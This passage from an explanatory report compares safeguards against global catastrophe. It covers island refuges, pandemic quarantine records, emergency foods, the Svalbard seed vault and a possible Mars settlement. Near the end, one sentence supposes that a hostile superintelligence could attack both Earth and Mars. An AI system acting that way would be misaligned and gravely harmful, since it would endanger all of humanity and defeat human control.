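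New Zealand's main weakness is its dependence on trade. The milk powder it normally exports could supply about 90 per cent of its people's calories even in the nuclear winter, but farmers and truck drivers need imported fuel and parts, and the country's only oil refinery closed in 2022. Boyd and Wilson warn that New Zealand could fall back to an eighteenth-century agricultural economy. Ord had found it hard to see why the country would lose most of its technology. The main reason to doubt his optimism is that a country with plenty of food could still lose its electricity grid for lack of spare parts.

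*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents and found no country that could resist every kind of global catastrophe. Australia appeared most often as a resilient place, but it depends on imported fuel, medicine and fertiliser, and its alliance with the United States could make it a nuclear target. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand. Boyd belongs to that group and co-wrote the review, so its agreement with his rankings does not independently confirm them.

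### What pandemics have shown

Islands have already served as refuges. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* concludes that strict quarantine of ships delayed influenza or kept it out in at least four places. American Samoa had no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

COVID-19 provided a larger test. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) reports that by January 2022, Western Australia had recorded 0.34 deaths per 100,000 people and New Zealand 1.1, compared with 255 in the United States. China, despite its long land borders, reported only 0.39, though outsiders suspected that it undercounted deaths. Trinidad and Tobago recorded 228 deaths per 100,000, even though it was among the ten islands that Boyd and Wilson rated highest.

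Baum and Adams distinguish closed refuges, which cut off all contact, from open ones, which allow some. Western Australia could stay open to trade because COVID-19 killed only a small share of those it infected. With a much deadlier disease, ships' crews might refuse to sail, and the refuge would have to live off its stored supplies. It would also have to keep the disease out until its people had effective protection. China lifted its COVID-19 controls in December 2022, and the wave of infections that followed probably killed more than a million people.

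### Food without much sunlight

The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argued in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014) that humanity could survive years of darkness on unusual foods. Denkenberger later co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how quickly producers could switch to them. These are some of the main candidates:

| Food | What producers would need | Experience outside models |
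|---|---|---|
| Potatoes and other hardy crops, grown nearer the equator | Seed, land and some sunlight | Farmers grow them in cool climates |
| Seaweed | Ropes, boats and suitable coasts | Farms harvest about 35 million wet tonnes a year, mostly in Asia |
| Sugar from wood | Converted paper mills or breweries | Germany made it in factories before and during the Second World War |
| Mushrooms grown on wood | 15 to 25 times as much wood per calorie as the sugar | Growers sell them, on a much smaller scale |
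| Bacteria fed on natural gas | Gas, electricity and large fermentation tanks | Factories make them for animal feed |

Each food works on some scale. The untested part is expanding production many times over during a disaster.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) examines how long the United States could feed itself if every crop died at once and none could grow again. If this happened in September, just before the main harvests, stored food and livestock could feed the country for about 22 months. This assumes that people accept rations of 2,100 kilocalories a day, waste much less, and eat the crops that now go to animals and fuel. Making sugar from wood in converted factories could add about three months, and extra fishing could add one.

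For the long term, Richards favours bacteria grown on natural gas. Feeding all Americans this way would take about 16 per cent of the country's yearly gas production, 6 per cent of its electricity and factories costing $530 billion. Growing enough crops under lamps would take almost seven times the country's electricity supply. The bacteria do not provide complete nutrition, so people would also need supplements or other foods. Richards concludes that the factories could probably be ready in time, but with little room for error.

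Production would have to expand enormously. One factory built in China in the early 2020s was designed to make 20,000 tonnes a year. At 4.5 kilocalories a gram, that would meet the calorie needs of about 120,000 people, so feeding the United States would take nearly 3,000 such factories. The Chinese factory cost about $1,600 for each person it could feed. At that rate, building enough factories to feed the whole world would cost $13 trillion, more than a tenth of yearly world output.

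Most countries would also have less time. *Nonindustrial pretreatment and enzymes can yield sufficient calories from lignocellulosic biomass* puts world food stocks at only four to six months' supply. Richards assumes a harsher loss of crops than any nuclear winter would bring, but he also assumes that people, power stations and factories are unharmed, whereas a nuclear war could destroy the industry needed to make the food.

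Simpler methods would help if industry failed. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* calculates that about 344 square metres of sugar beet and spinach could feed one person for a year. A town of 100,000 would therefore need about 34 square kilometres at normal yields, and more in a nuclear winter.

Larger grain reserves would give people more time to respond in any of these cases. An extra year's supply for everyone would be about 1.8 billion tonnes, roughly 60 per cent of a world cereal harvest, and would cost $450 billion at $250 a tonne. Buying it quickly would raise prices and leave poor people hungry now. Spreading the purchases over 20 years, at about 3 per cent of each harvest, would be far more manageable.

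### Seeds and code in the Arctic

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008, holds more than 1.3 million seed samples in an Arctic mountain at −18°C. It backs up seed banks elsewhere. After the Syrian war cut researchers off from their collection near Aleppo, they withdrew duplicates from the vault, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and returned fresh seed.

That rescue depended on aircraft, research farms and trained staff, which survivors of a global collapse might lack. Survivors in Australia would be nearly 15,000 kilometres from the vault. The vault protects the variety that plant breeders need, but it is not a food reserve, and its seeds would take years to help. If a sample contains 500 grains of wheat and each harvest multiplies them 40-fold, the fourth harvest would produce about 50 tonnes, enough to sow 340 hectares.

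In 2020 GitHub, a website where programmers share code, stored a copy of its public projects on 186 reels of film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. The film should last for centuries. People could read a guide in five languages with a magnifying lens, but they would need a scanner and a computer to decode most of the code, which is stored as patterns of dots. Survivors who could build a computer would already have solved much harder problems than rewriting its software. The archive would be more useful after a milder disaster in which computers survived, though many other copies of important programs would probably survive too.

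Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, doubts that even ordinary books would help a very small group of survivors much, because machines would soon break down and the survivors couldn't apply much of what the books taught. He suggests that a refuge should instead house real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers with their own tools. This makes sense for 100 people, but a million survivors could use books on medicine, farming and metalworking. Paper manuals kept in many inhabited places would serve them better than one distant archive, especially if some people practised the skills.

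### Vinge's young old people

Vinge thought research into extending healthy life might be among the most important work for humanity's long-term safety. Longer-lived people would have a reason to plan centuries ahead, and some would eventually remember the distant past. He compared them to the oldest members of early human tribes, aged 35 to 65, whose experience may have helped the others.

People could conceivably live for several centuries if medicine can stop ageing. With a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of death from other causes, 61 per cent of people would live another 500 years. But nobody knows how to stop ageing, and people who expect to live longer may not plan further ahead. Today's 20-year-olds can expect to live about 60 more years, yet many save nothing for retirement.

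The main objection is that long-lived people could entrench their power and opinions. Vinge denied that many old people would deaden society, because he meant people who stayed young in mind and body. That addresses the worry about frailty but makes the one about power worse, since a healthy dictator could rule for centuries.

Evidence on how much death renews societies is mixed. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that 79 dictators died in office between 1946 and 2014, and that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. A successor may still change course, as China's leaders did after Mao. In science, the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that after an eminent life scientist died early, outsiders published more in that scientist's field, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Term limits and retirement ages could reduce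 entrenchment in democracies and universities, but a dictator can abolish them. Vinge listed the long-term effect of many "young old people" among the questions nobody could answer.

### Comparison with a settlement in space

The physical safeguards differ greatly in cost and readiness:

| Safeguard | Most useful against | Cost | Readiness | Outside supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed refuge | Engineered pandemics, violent famine | Cheap grain, expensive building and staff | A few years | None until its stocks run out |
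| Prepared island | Nuclear winter, pandemics | Mostly planning, fuel and spare parts | Partly ready now | Fuel, medicine and machinery in the long run |
| Emergency foods | Nuclear or volcanic winter | $530 billion in factories in Richards's US case | Months to years after the disaster | Working industry for several of them |
| Seed vault | Loss of crop varieties | About $9 million to build | In use | Transport and skilled growers |
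| Self-sufficient settlement | Disasters confined to Earth | $2 trillion for launches alone, at SpaceX's target price | Late this century at the earliest | None |

Over the next few decades, safeguards on Earth are a better investment than a settlement on Mars, which would save almost nobody on Earth. Emergency foods might prevent billions of deaths in a nuclear winter.

A settlement's extra protection is narrower than it first appears. Settlers would have to live in sealed habitats, and people could build similar habitats underground on Earth for much less. Even after a large asteroid impact, Earth would still have normal gravity, plenty of water and far more air than Mars. Only a settlement elsewhere would help against disasters that destroyed even the best refuges on Earth:

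- *Destruction of the whole planet.* An asteroid hundreds of kilometres across could boil the oceans. Beckstead also mentions self-replicating machines that consume everything, and physics experiments that go wrong. Settlers would survive these if the damage stayed on Earth.
- *Permanent loss of a livable Earth.* A refuge could wait out decades of radiation, but its equipment would eventually fail if the surface never became habitable again. The brightening Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, and people would eventually have to move beyond Mars too.
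- *A determined enemy.* A government or group that controlled Earth could hunt down everyone in its refuges. Distance would protect settlers only if the enemy could not reach them.

A hostile superintelligence could probably attack both worlds, so it does not belong on this list. Planet-destroying disasters are a weak reason to hurry because they are either extremely rare or speculative. A determined enemy is harder to dismiss, but it might also have rockets that could reach the other world.
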